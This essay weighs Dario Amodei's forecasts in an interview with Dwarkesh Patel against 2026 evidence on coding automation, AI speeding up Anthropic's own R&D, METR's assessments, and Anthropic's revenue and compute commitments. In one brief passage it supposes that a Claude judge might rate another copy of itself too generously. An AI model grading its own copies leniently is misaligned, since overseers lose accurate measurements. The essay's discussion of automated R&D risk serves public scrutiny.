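The history is accurate but selective, because people recount the barriers that fell. It also overstates the role of compute. Models became good at reasoning after developers added a new stage of training, with large amounts of reinforcement learning on checkable problems. That fits Amodei's list of ingredients, which includes a scalable objective, but someone had to find that objective. The improvement in agents' memory in 2026 also came partly from better software around the model.

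Evidence from the ten months after the interview supports both Amodei and Patel. By September, the best model had almost stopped losing track of material in contexts of up to a million tokens, and it had nearly solved the original OSWorld. But the second version of OSWorld then showed that models were unreliable in ways short tasks had hidden, which is the pattern Patel described. Amodei can reply that models are improving quickly on the new version too.

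The forecast depends on how many gaps remain and whether they will close together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three remain and each has an 80% chance of closing within three years. If they are independent, the chance that all three close is 0.8³, or 51%, coincidentally about the odds Amodei gave. If there are six, because three have yet to be discovered, the chance falls to 26%. But if the gaps share a cause, so that whatever closes one closes the rest, the chance stays at 80% however many there are. Amodei believes something like this last case. The record of 2026 fits it fairly well for computer use and long context, which improved together, but poorly for continual learning, where the same improvements have not yet produced an agent that gets better at its job.

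## Coding and AI's part in building its successors

These gaps may close sooner if AI helps researchers close them. AI companies build their models largely by writing and running software, so a model that programs well speeds up work on the next one. Amodei said in the interview that he thought this was already happening at Anthropic, but that the effect was still small. He had also made a bold short-term forecast about coding, and its deadline had passed.

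### From writing code to doing the whole job

Amodei told Patel that models were "already almost there for software engineering". Patel asked by what measure, since compilers already write all the machine code. A compiler translates a program from a language people can read, such as C or Rust, into the instructions a processor runs. Compilers save programmers a great deal of work, but they don't do a programmer's job.

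Amodei agreed, and described a ladder:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes 100% of the lines.
3. AI does 90% of software engineers' tasks from end to end, including compiling, setting up clusters and environments, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does 100% of the tasks that software engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Amodei called AI writing 90% of the lines of code "a very weak criterion". An engineer who writes one line in ten still has to understand the other nine, and that one line is probably the hardest. The AI also has to stop and wait for the engineer to write it, whereas an AI that needs no human-written lines can work through the night.

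An AI that writes every line of code is still a kind of compiler if a person has to specify each function in detail. End-to-end work means turning a vague request into working software, including finding out why the program fails on a particular machine. An AI that does 90% of these tasks lets each engineer handle up to ten times as much work, but the company still needs engineers with their present skills until AI does the remaining 10% too.

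Even then, Amodei expected engineers to find higher-level work, such as managing the AIs. If each engineer gets ten times as much done and customers want ten times as much software, the number of jobs stays the same. Something like this happened after compilers arrived, when programs became much larger and the number of programmers grew. Amodei thinks the 90% drop in demand will come eventually. He used farming to make a similar argument in his January essay.

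### The March 2025 forecast

In March 2025, an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations asked Amodei how AI would affect jobs. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". He expected programmers to still decide what a program should do, how it should fit with other code and whether its design was secure, until AI took over "all those little islands" too.

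This was bold even as a forecast about his own company. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which came out in June 2026, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. (Merged code is code that engineers have accepted into a shared codebase.)

The six months ended in September 2025. That autumn, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20 to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence for exact numbers, but both estimates are too far below the forecast 90% for rounding to explain the difference. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI, would not have been surprised by 90%, but only for frontend code, the part of a program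 that users see.

Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Greenblatt examined this exchange in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a little over seven months after the forecast. Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, he estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the merged code across the company and 90% only on a minority of teams. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code counted, including single-use scripts.

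Greenblatt interpreted "three to six months" as implying about a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six months. He thought 9 to 15 months was more realistic, and estimated that his forecast would have beaten Amodei's by "a little over 1 bit", meaning that he would have given the prediction's failure more than twice the probability that Amodei did. He was more troubled by the phrase "absolutely true", which many journalists repeated without the qualification that followed it.

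In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", naming Anthropic and many people who use its models. In October, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

| When | Claude's share of Anthropic's code | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code |
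| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged code, as Greenblatt estimated it |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged code that Anthropic could attribute to Claude |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Code contributions |

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months was wrong. He did not limit it to some places, and it was far off for the industry as a whole. At Anthropic, the AI-written share of merged code probably did not reach 90% until after May 2026, at least 14 months after he spoke. His defense works only if throwaway scripts are counted. Anthropic concedes this indirectly in a note, where it explains that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. It adds that the 80% figure is conservative, because it cannot trace all of Claude's code and other tools generate some of the rest automatically.

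The twelve-month forecast is harder to judge because the word "may" allows for failure. It came true for some individuals. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January that he had written no code himself for more than two months. In March 2026 the forecast was not yet true of Anthropic as a whole, and much less of the industry. Amodei was roughly a year too early, but a rise from a few percent to over 80% in about 15 months is still closer to what he described than to what most people expected in early 2025.

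### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

Patel cared more about productivity than about who typed the code. He asked why there was no "renaissance of software" if the tools were so good, and brought up a study in which developers felt faster with AI but were slower.

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran this trial for METR and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on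 each of the 246 tasks. Most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers measured the change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact AI increased the time they took by 19%, so a task that would have taken two hours took about 2 hours 23 minutes. The confidence interval ran from a 2% increase to a 39% increase. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers', as economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

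Many studies count lines of code or finished tasks, which AI can inflate without anyone getting more done. This study avoided that problem by having developers define the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. But it had a small sample of 16 developers, they knew their projects unusually well, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues wrote that the result did not show that AI is useless in other settings, or that later models would not help in this one. The finding about perception should last longer than the finding about speed, since newer models do not obviously make people better at judging how much time they have saved.

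Patel described the 20% as a drop in how much code the developers got merged, although the trial measured how long tasks took. Amodei didn't dispute the study, but said that the gain within Anthropic was "really unambiguous", that the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it saw the results in new models every few months. He also asked why Anthropic would worry about competitors using its tools if the tools secretly made people less productive.

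Anthropic's engineers were using better models than the developers in the trial, so they may well have been faster. The rest of the reply is weak, because new models depend on chips, staff and ideas as well as coding speed, and the developers in the trial were also confident that AI was helping. Amodei cited no experiment comparing similar work at Anthropic with and without AI.

In August 2025, METR began repeating its earlier study on a larger scale and with newer AI tools. It paid 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones $50 an hour. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), from late February, estimates that AI cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

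Neither result rules out zero effect, and METR considered the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Those who thought AI helped them most were the most likely to decline to take part, or to leave out tasks where it helped. This probably made the estimated speedups too low, and METR concluded that AI had likely sped up open-source developers by late 2025. The lower pay may also have changed who took part. The experiment became harder to run as the tools became more popular, so there is still no good randomized estimate for 2026 models.

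### The 15–20% estimate and the snowball

Patel had one more reason for doubt. If a better coding model helps a company build the next model faster, the company that leads in coding should pull ahead. Instead, he saw Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "shifting around the podium every few months".

Amodei replied that the effect had been too small to matter until recently. He guessed that coding models now gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. By "total factor" he appears to have meant all the work of developing AI, not just the programming. He did not explain how he reached these figures, and judging by his wording they are rough personal estimates.

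These numbers are enough to answer Patel's objection. In six months, a company working 5% faster than a rival gains nine days, too few to notice between model releases. At 20%, it gains more than five weeks. The real advantage is smaller, because the rival also has coding models, and Amodei complained that he could not fully stop competitors from using Anthropic's.

Amodei expected the effect to snowball, "10%, 20%, 25%, 40%". He called this a soft takeoff, with smooth but fairly steep exponential growth, and contrasted it with a caricature in which AI starts improving itself and surrounds the sun with machinery moments later. Mentioning Amdahl's law, he said that for this growth to continue, Anthropic would have to remove whatever still prevented AI from completing the loop without people.

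### Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the gain from speeding up one part of a computation is limited by that part's share of the total time. The same limit applies when a fast-thinking AI works on a project with slow experiments. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. Suppose coding is 40% of the work of building a model, and AI makes it ten times as fast. A project that took 100 days would then take 64, with 4 for coding and 60 for everything else, making it about 1.56 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 60 days.

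| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

Once AI does its part of the work ten times as fast, a company gains far more by giving AI more of the work than by speeding up that part further. The upper rungs of Amodei's ladder therefore matter much more than the share of code that AI writes.

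The formula also works in reverse. If coding was 40% of the work, an overall speedup of 15–20% means that coding had become only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. That is plausible even for a company whose AI writes most of its code. In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that engineers would get less than twice as much done when AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value. A reader of his article would have been surprised by anything under four times as much, because engineers at good companies still have to answer for the quality of what they merge.

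Anthropic has since run into this limit. The company reports in *When AI builds itself* that human code review became a bottleneck once engineers were submitting more code. It now also has Claude check every proposed change. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Employees also have many more ideas than the company can pursue, and faster programming does not help much with choosing among them.

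### What Anthropic has measured since

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Anthropic reported in its October filing that code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If both figures count the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a few months. It is very unlikely that engineers became five times as useful in that time. Agents can now rewrite whole programs in days, which adds an enormous number of lines but few new capabilities.

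The eightfold figure is still informative, as a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR shows. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of that other work. Faster coding could then at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means either that the other work became faster too, or that engineers now write code they would not have bothered to write before. One contributor to the discussion described the second case, in which a team can test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as it used to.

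In a March 2026 Anthropic survey, 130 employees on its research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, a model the company then used internally, than they would have without AI. The median estimate was four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers overestimate these gains. METR criticized a separate survey in Anthropic's February risk report for problems including its small sample and the way the company framed its questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

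Even a correct figure for employees' productivity gains would not show how much faster AI development as a whole is moving. Anthropic argued that doubling overall progress would take a productivity uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt found this very hard to believe. He guessed that progress would double if every researcher worked about five times as fast, while Anthropic's argument implied they would have to work about 40 times as fast.

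In September, Anthropic published a more direct estimate of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) Claude does. It said Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share had been under 1% in February, when Amodei spoke to Patel. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own successor.

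*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a news report from the Chinese outlet IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge rated it on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

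Anthropic's own models produced these ratings from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders cannot check them, and a model might rate another copy of itself too generously. The figure also does not show whether the tasks Claude leads are important, or how much sooner they get done. It is still more useful than the share of code for placing Anthropic on Amodei's ladder. If Claude leads about a quarter of the work and writes over 90% of the code, Anthropic has passed the lowest rung but is still a long way from having AI do 90% of an engineer's tasks. This comparison is loose because AI R&D is broader than software engineering.

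Deciding what to work on is the hardest part to hand over. Anthropic picked 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked various models what they would do instead. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. But picking moments when the researcher had done badly favored the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

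Claude does much better once someone has set the goal. In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the safety problem of how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

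### Whether Anthropic is really moving twice as fast

By September, Amodei was describing a speedup much larger than 15–20%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower development, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". He gave no figure for the speedup in the essay.

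In November, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on test scores, compute and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

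The central measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025 to October 2026, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged the overall ratio to be about 2, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

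Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, making the later improvement look larger than it was, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear when METR adds models that Anthropic has kept internal.

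METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, with other factors contributing in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR also warned that the speedup might apply only to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. Research taste and the other hard-to-check abilities that Amodei was least sure about may not be improving faster.

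The biggest problem is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers, so readers have to trust METR on how much of the speedup AI caused. Anthropic had reason to exaggerate the speedup because it was about to sell shares to the public, but METR also found that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

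These findings fit Amodei's snowball better than one might expect, given that it rests on two guesses. An increase from 5% to between 15% and 20% in six months is a three- to fourfold rise. At that rate, the speedup from AI would have reached between 65% and 127% after another eight months, from February to October. METR's central figures, a doubling of the pace with 80% of the increase due to AI, imply a speedup of about 80%. Amodei's sequence, which went from 10% to 40% in three steps, now looks too cautious. Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speedup, a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

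Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speedup for researchers. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods, and AI has not made the compute grow faster. If each normally supplies half of the progress, better methods must arrive three times as fast to double the total, because ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. Cotra estimates a speedup of two to three times.

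Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where compute matters as much as labor, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labor and experimental compute. With the same compute, finding better methods three times as fast then takes nine times as much labor, and twice as fast takes four times as much. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times to allow for the easiest ideas running out. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times. It is encouraging that these two figures are close, but Cotra's assumptions are rough and staff reports of this kind have been wrong before.

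The need for new ideas works against the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Human staff numbers grow at about the old rate, so AI has to keep adding more labor just to maintain the doubled pace. METR found no compute or data bottleneck holding Anthropic back, and the company's researchers described "signs of life" of AI contributing autonomously to the most important parts of training. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but it starts from about a year of faster progress on tasks that are easy to grade, so it should not carry much weight yet.

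Halving Amodei's dates would be just as hasty, because he probably already allowed for some of this acceleration in his hunch of one to three years. In the same interview, he described how AI increasingly speeds up its own development. At twice the old pace, three years of progress would take 18 months, which would move the late end of his range from February 2029 to August 2027.

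## Revenue, compute purchases and whether they match the forecast

Anthropic has to order data centers a year or two before it can use them, so its orders are a clue to what it expects. In the interview, Patel thought the orders did not fit the forecast. Two months earlier, Amodei had told DealBook that Anthropic was scaling up its compute more responsibly than its competitors. Patel said that AI workers who could do everything a Nobel Prize winner can do would have a market worth trillions of dollars, so anyone who expected them within three years should want the biggest data center possible. Caution seemed rational to him only if someone expected them later.

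Anthropic spent less than some rivals, though how much less is hard to say. Ma compared the $50 billion Anthropic promised for American data centers with the 2026 budgets of Amazon ($200 billion), Alphabet (up to $185 billion) and Meta (up to $135 billion). But these companies also build for many other businesses, and Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with chips. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic spent "somewhat less than some of the other players" but still bought on a scale comparable to the biggest.

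### Two fast curves

Amodei said his views are consistent because the forecast is about capability, while compute purchases depend on revenue. He expected AI to spread faster than any previous technology, but "not infinitely fast". He was fairly sure about the technology and less sure how long it would then take to bring in trillions in revenue, which he put at one or two years, or conceivably five.

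The shorter delays match growth rates he gave elsewhere in the interview. He thought a country of geniuses might let a company with revenue already in the hundreds of billions grow three- to fivefold a year, or even tenfold. Starting from $200 billion, revenue would reach $1 trillion in one year at fivefold growth, or $1.8 trillion in two years at threefold growth. Reaching $2 trillion in five years would require growth of only 58% a year.

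Patel's "hot take" was that "diffusion is cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. Employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages, even though hiring people is a hassle and a bad candidate can look like a good one. He argued that AI should be easier to hire. It can read a company's entire Slack and shared files in minutes, its copies can share what they know, and an employer who has vetted one copy can hire as many more as it likes. If companies still prefer people, he thinks the AI probably isn't good enough.

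Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code. It is very easy to set up, so a developer at a large company could start using it as quickly as one at a startup. In practice, startups adopt it many months sooner than, for example, a large food company. The large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and its leaders have to decide that it is worth $50 million, then explain it to the managers below them and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

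This is good evidence that diffusion is more than an excuse, because both kinds of company are buying the same model for the same kind of work. The comparison isn't perfect, since large companies may also have older software that models handle less well. But the delays in this example are months, and Amodei was allowing for years. Patel's argument also gets stronger as AI improves, because a capable enough AI could do much of the paperwork needed to adopt it. Amodei said the model could do one such chore, rewriting an old program, but someone had to tell it to.

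### Buying for the wrong growth path

Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from almost nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. If it starts at $10 billion and multiplies by g each year, then after t years it is

R = $10 billion × gᵗ

If revenue grows tenfold a year, it reaches $100 billion after one year and $1 trillion after two, at the end of 2027. If it grows fivefold, it reaches $50 billion and then $250 billion. The $5 trillion commitment that Amodei ruled out would have bought $1 trillion of compute a year for five years from the end of 2027. If revenue then came to $250 billion, Anthropic would be short by $750 billion a year. He said that even with revenue of $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. Anthropic could try to resell the chips, but if demand for AI had fallen short across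 the industry, other companies would be selling too.

The $800 billion example holds only if Anthropic planned to spend all its expected revenue on compute. Later in the interview, Amodei used a simplified model in which $100 billion of compute, half for training and half for serving customers, supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, $1 trillion of revenue requires about $667 billion of compute. If Anthropic bought that much compute and earned only $800 billion, it would have about $133 billion left for salaries and other costs, and would survive.

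The table compares this purchase with one of $300 billion a year, the smaller amount Amodei mentioned. At the same ratio, $300 billion of compute can support at most $450 billion of revenue, even if demand is higher. The last three columns show annual revenue minus the cost of compute, in billions of dollars.

| Growth from 2026 | Demand at end of 2027 | $1 trillion of compute | $667 billion of compute | $300 billion of compute |
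|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 1,000 | 0 | +333 | +150 |
| Fivefold a year | 250 | −750 | −417 | −50 |
| Tenfold, starting a year late | 100 | −900 | −567 | −200 |

Amodei's point therefore holds even under the more generous assumption. A company that buys for tenfold growth can withstand a shortfall of a third, but not a year's delay or a halving of the growth rate.

### Whether the caution shows doubt about the date

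In Amodei's simplified model, an extra dollar of compute earns 50 cents of profit if there is enough demand and loses a dollar if there isn't. If p is the chance of enough demand, the purchase makes money on average only when 0.5p > 1 − p, or p > 2/3. So even a company that didn't mind the risk of bankruptcy should buy for the fast path only if it thinks that path is more than twice as likely as the slow one.

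Amodei was much less certain. He said only that "a part of my brain wonders" whether revenue would keep growing tenfold, and he guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. He put the odds of the "country of geniuses" arriving within three years at about even, and expected most of the revenue to come later. These estimates justify caution in buying compute, and the risk of financial ruin strengthens the case for it. His caution does not show that he privately expects a later date.

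Anthropic's compute orders are weak evidence about when its leaders expect the "country of geniuses", because a skeptic and a believer who both fear bankruptcy may buy similar amounts. Patel remarked that Amodei's position would also suit someone who thought AI was ten years away from producing trillions of dollars of value. Amodei replied, "That's just not my view".

Patel's argument about competition was stronger. Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring substantially more than spending $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. If a model's score rises with the logarithm of compute, as Amodei says, 3.3 times as much compute gives the same gain as about 13 months of growth at the industry's rate of threefold a year. That would be a large lead in a race where Amodei thinks whoever reaches certain levels first gains an advantage.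 He answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

### The industry's sum and "trillions before 2030"

Patel then argued that even the longest timeline in Amodei's hunch should make Anthropic want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei responded with an estimate for the whole industry, multiplying the compute it was building by a cost of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year.

| Year | Compute, in gigawatts | Annual cost |
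|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 | $100–225 billion |
| 2027 | 30–40 | $300–600 billion |
| 2028 | 100 | $1–1.5 trillion |
| 2029 | 300 | $3–4.5 trillion |

"You're getting exactly what you predict," Amodei told Patel. If he meant capacity added each year, the total in 2029 would be about 450 gigawatts and would cost $4.5–6.75 trillion. Even 300 gigawatts is more than half of average US electricity use, so the industry may well run short of power plants and grid connections before it runs short of money.

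This calculation only partly answers Patel. If compute kept tripling, the industry would be spending on the scale the forecast implies, but nobody had yet ordered most of the compute for 2029. Spending that much would also carry the risk of ruin that Amodei warned about. In his simplified model, a compute bill of $3–4.5 trillion needs revenue of $4.5–6.75 trillion, which is 9 to 13.5% of the wages Patel mentioned. If diffusion is slow, some of the companies buying this compute will have bought too much, which is the mistake Amodei says Anthropic is avoiding.

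Amodei based his forecast of trillions in revenue before 2030 on the slowest case he found plausible. In that case, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions. He suspected that it would happen sooner. The argument would fail if the geniuses arrived in 2029 or revenue took three years to reach the trillions. But AI would need to do less to earn trillions than the amount may suggest, since $1 trillion is only 2% of the world's wages by Patel's figure.

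### What Anthropic earned in 2026

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That was $10 billion more than a month earlier, as TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reported. The table compares these figures, in billions of dollars, with what steady growth from $10 billion would have produced by the same dates.

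| Date in 2026 | Actual | Tenfold path | Fivefold path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | About 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 February | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| 30 September | 71 | 56 | 33 |
| 31 October | 81 | 68 | 38 |

Anthropic was ahead of the tenfold path. If it added $10 billion in each of the last two months, it would end the year at about $101 billion, almost exactly the figure Amodei had used for continued tenfold growth.

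Anthropic calculates annualized revenue from 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions. It cautions that nobody outside the company has verified the figure, which is neither a forecast nor revenue under standard accounting rules. But the figure agrees well with Anthropic's recorded revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate.

Growth was much less steady than it looks in the table. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Over a full year, the second quarter's pace would multiply revenue by 35 and the third quarter's by 4.7. October's monthly growth of 14% would multiply it by 4.9. Anthropic was on the tenfold path because of its unusually fast growth in the second quarter, and had since been growing at close to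 the fivefold rate. If revenue keeps growing at that rate from $100 billion, it will reach just under $500 billion at the end of 2027, about half of what Anthropic would need to pay for $1 trillion of compute.

Part of the slowdown came from price cuts and contract discounts, which took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz blames a run of models that users disliked, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable models. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, but it was not clearly faster in October than in the summer. Anthropic warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026).

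Still, the year went much better than Amodei had predicted, because he had guessed that revenue growth would slow in 2026 and over the whole year it barely did. His forecast for the end of the decade also looks more plausible than it did in February. Anthropic's revenue alone would rise from $100 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2029 if it grew 2.2-fold a year, less than half its recent rate.

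Companies increased their spending on Claude about eightfold in ten months, so slow procurement did not delay adoption much, even though models still had the gaps Patel complained about. By September, about 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million over twelve months. But $81 billion in revenue is only 0.16% of $50 trillion in wages, so Patel can fairly say that employers still overwhelmingly prefer to hire people.

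### What Anthropic bought

By November, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of spending, nearly all of it on compute and related infrastructure. The $1 trillion that Amodei had said could bankrupt the company was an annual figure, while this total is spread over many years. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from October 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due from 2031 to 2045.

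Anthropic could pay the first year's commitments out of revenue at October's level, and at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover them twice. After that, the commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. In Amodei's simplified model, this much compute supports $176 billion of revenue, which is below even the fivefold path's $250 billion for the end of 2027. The average is also close to Patel's guess that Anthropic might spend $100 billion a year on compute by 2027 or 2028, which Amodei had dismissed as too small. As of November, Anthropic had not bought enough compute for a world with trillions of dollars in revenue, though it will probably order more, since it still had time to do so for 2029 and 2030.

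Longer contracts carry the risk that Amodei described. Kahn pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that some require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it, while its customers can leave at any time. That weakens Amodei's claim that Anthropic could afford to commit because businesses are less fickle than consumers.

Shorter contracts give Anthropic a partial hedge. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements with SpaceX that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can drop this compute if demand falls, but SpaceX can also withdraw it before Anthropic's own longer-term capacity is ready.

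Anthropic's mistake in 2026 was buying too little compute. It spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Amodei had told Patel that an AI company makes a profit when it underestimates demand, because customers take up chips it had set aside for research, and a loss when it overestimates demand. The second quarter fits this, with an operating profit of $974 million two years before the date he had given investors. The third quarter doesn't fit, because Anthropic again underestimated demand but rented extra chips at much higher prices and made an operating loss of $567 million.

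The loss makes the mistake look worse than it was, because it includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, the operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the expensive compute. On $17 billion of revenue, that drop is about $700 million. Anthropic may also have lost sales for lack of chips, but the total is still far less than the hundreds of billions it could have lost by buying far too much compute. The third quarter therefore supports Amodei's argument that buying too little is a less serious mistake than buying too much.

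### The stock market listing and the charge of self-interest

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion in its IPO, which beat SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports that investors bought shares despite fears of an AI bubble. The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

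A value of $1.5 trillion is about 19 times October's annualized revenue, compared with 27 times in February. Investors sure of $1 trillion in revenue by the end of 2027 would presumably have paid more than 1.5 times that revenue for the company. The actual investors seem to have expected rapid growth, but not another year or more of tenfold annual growth.

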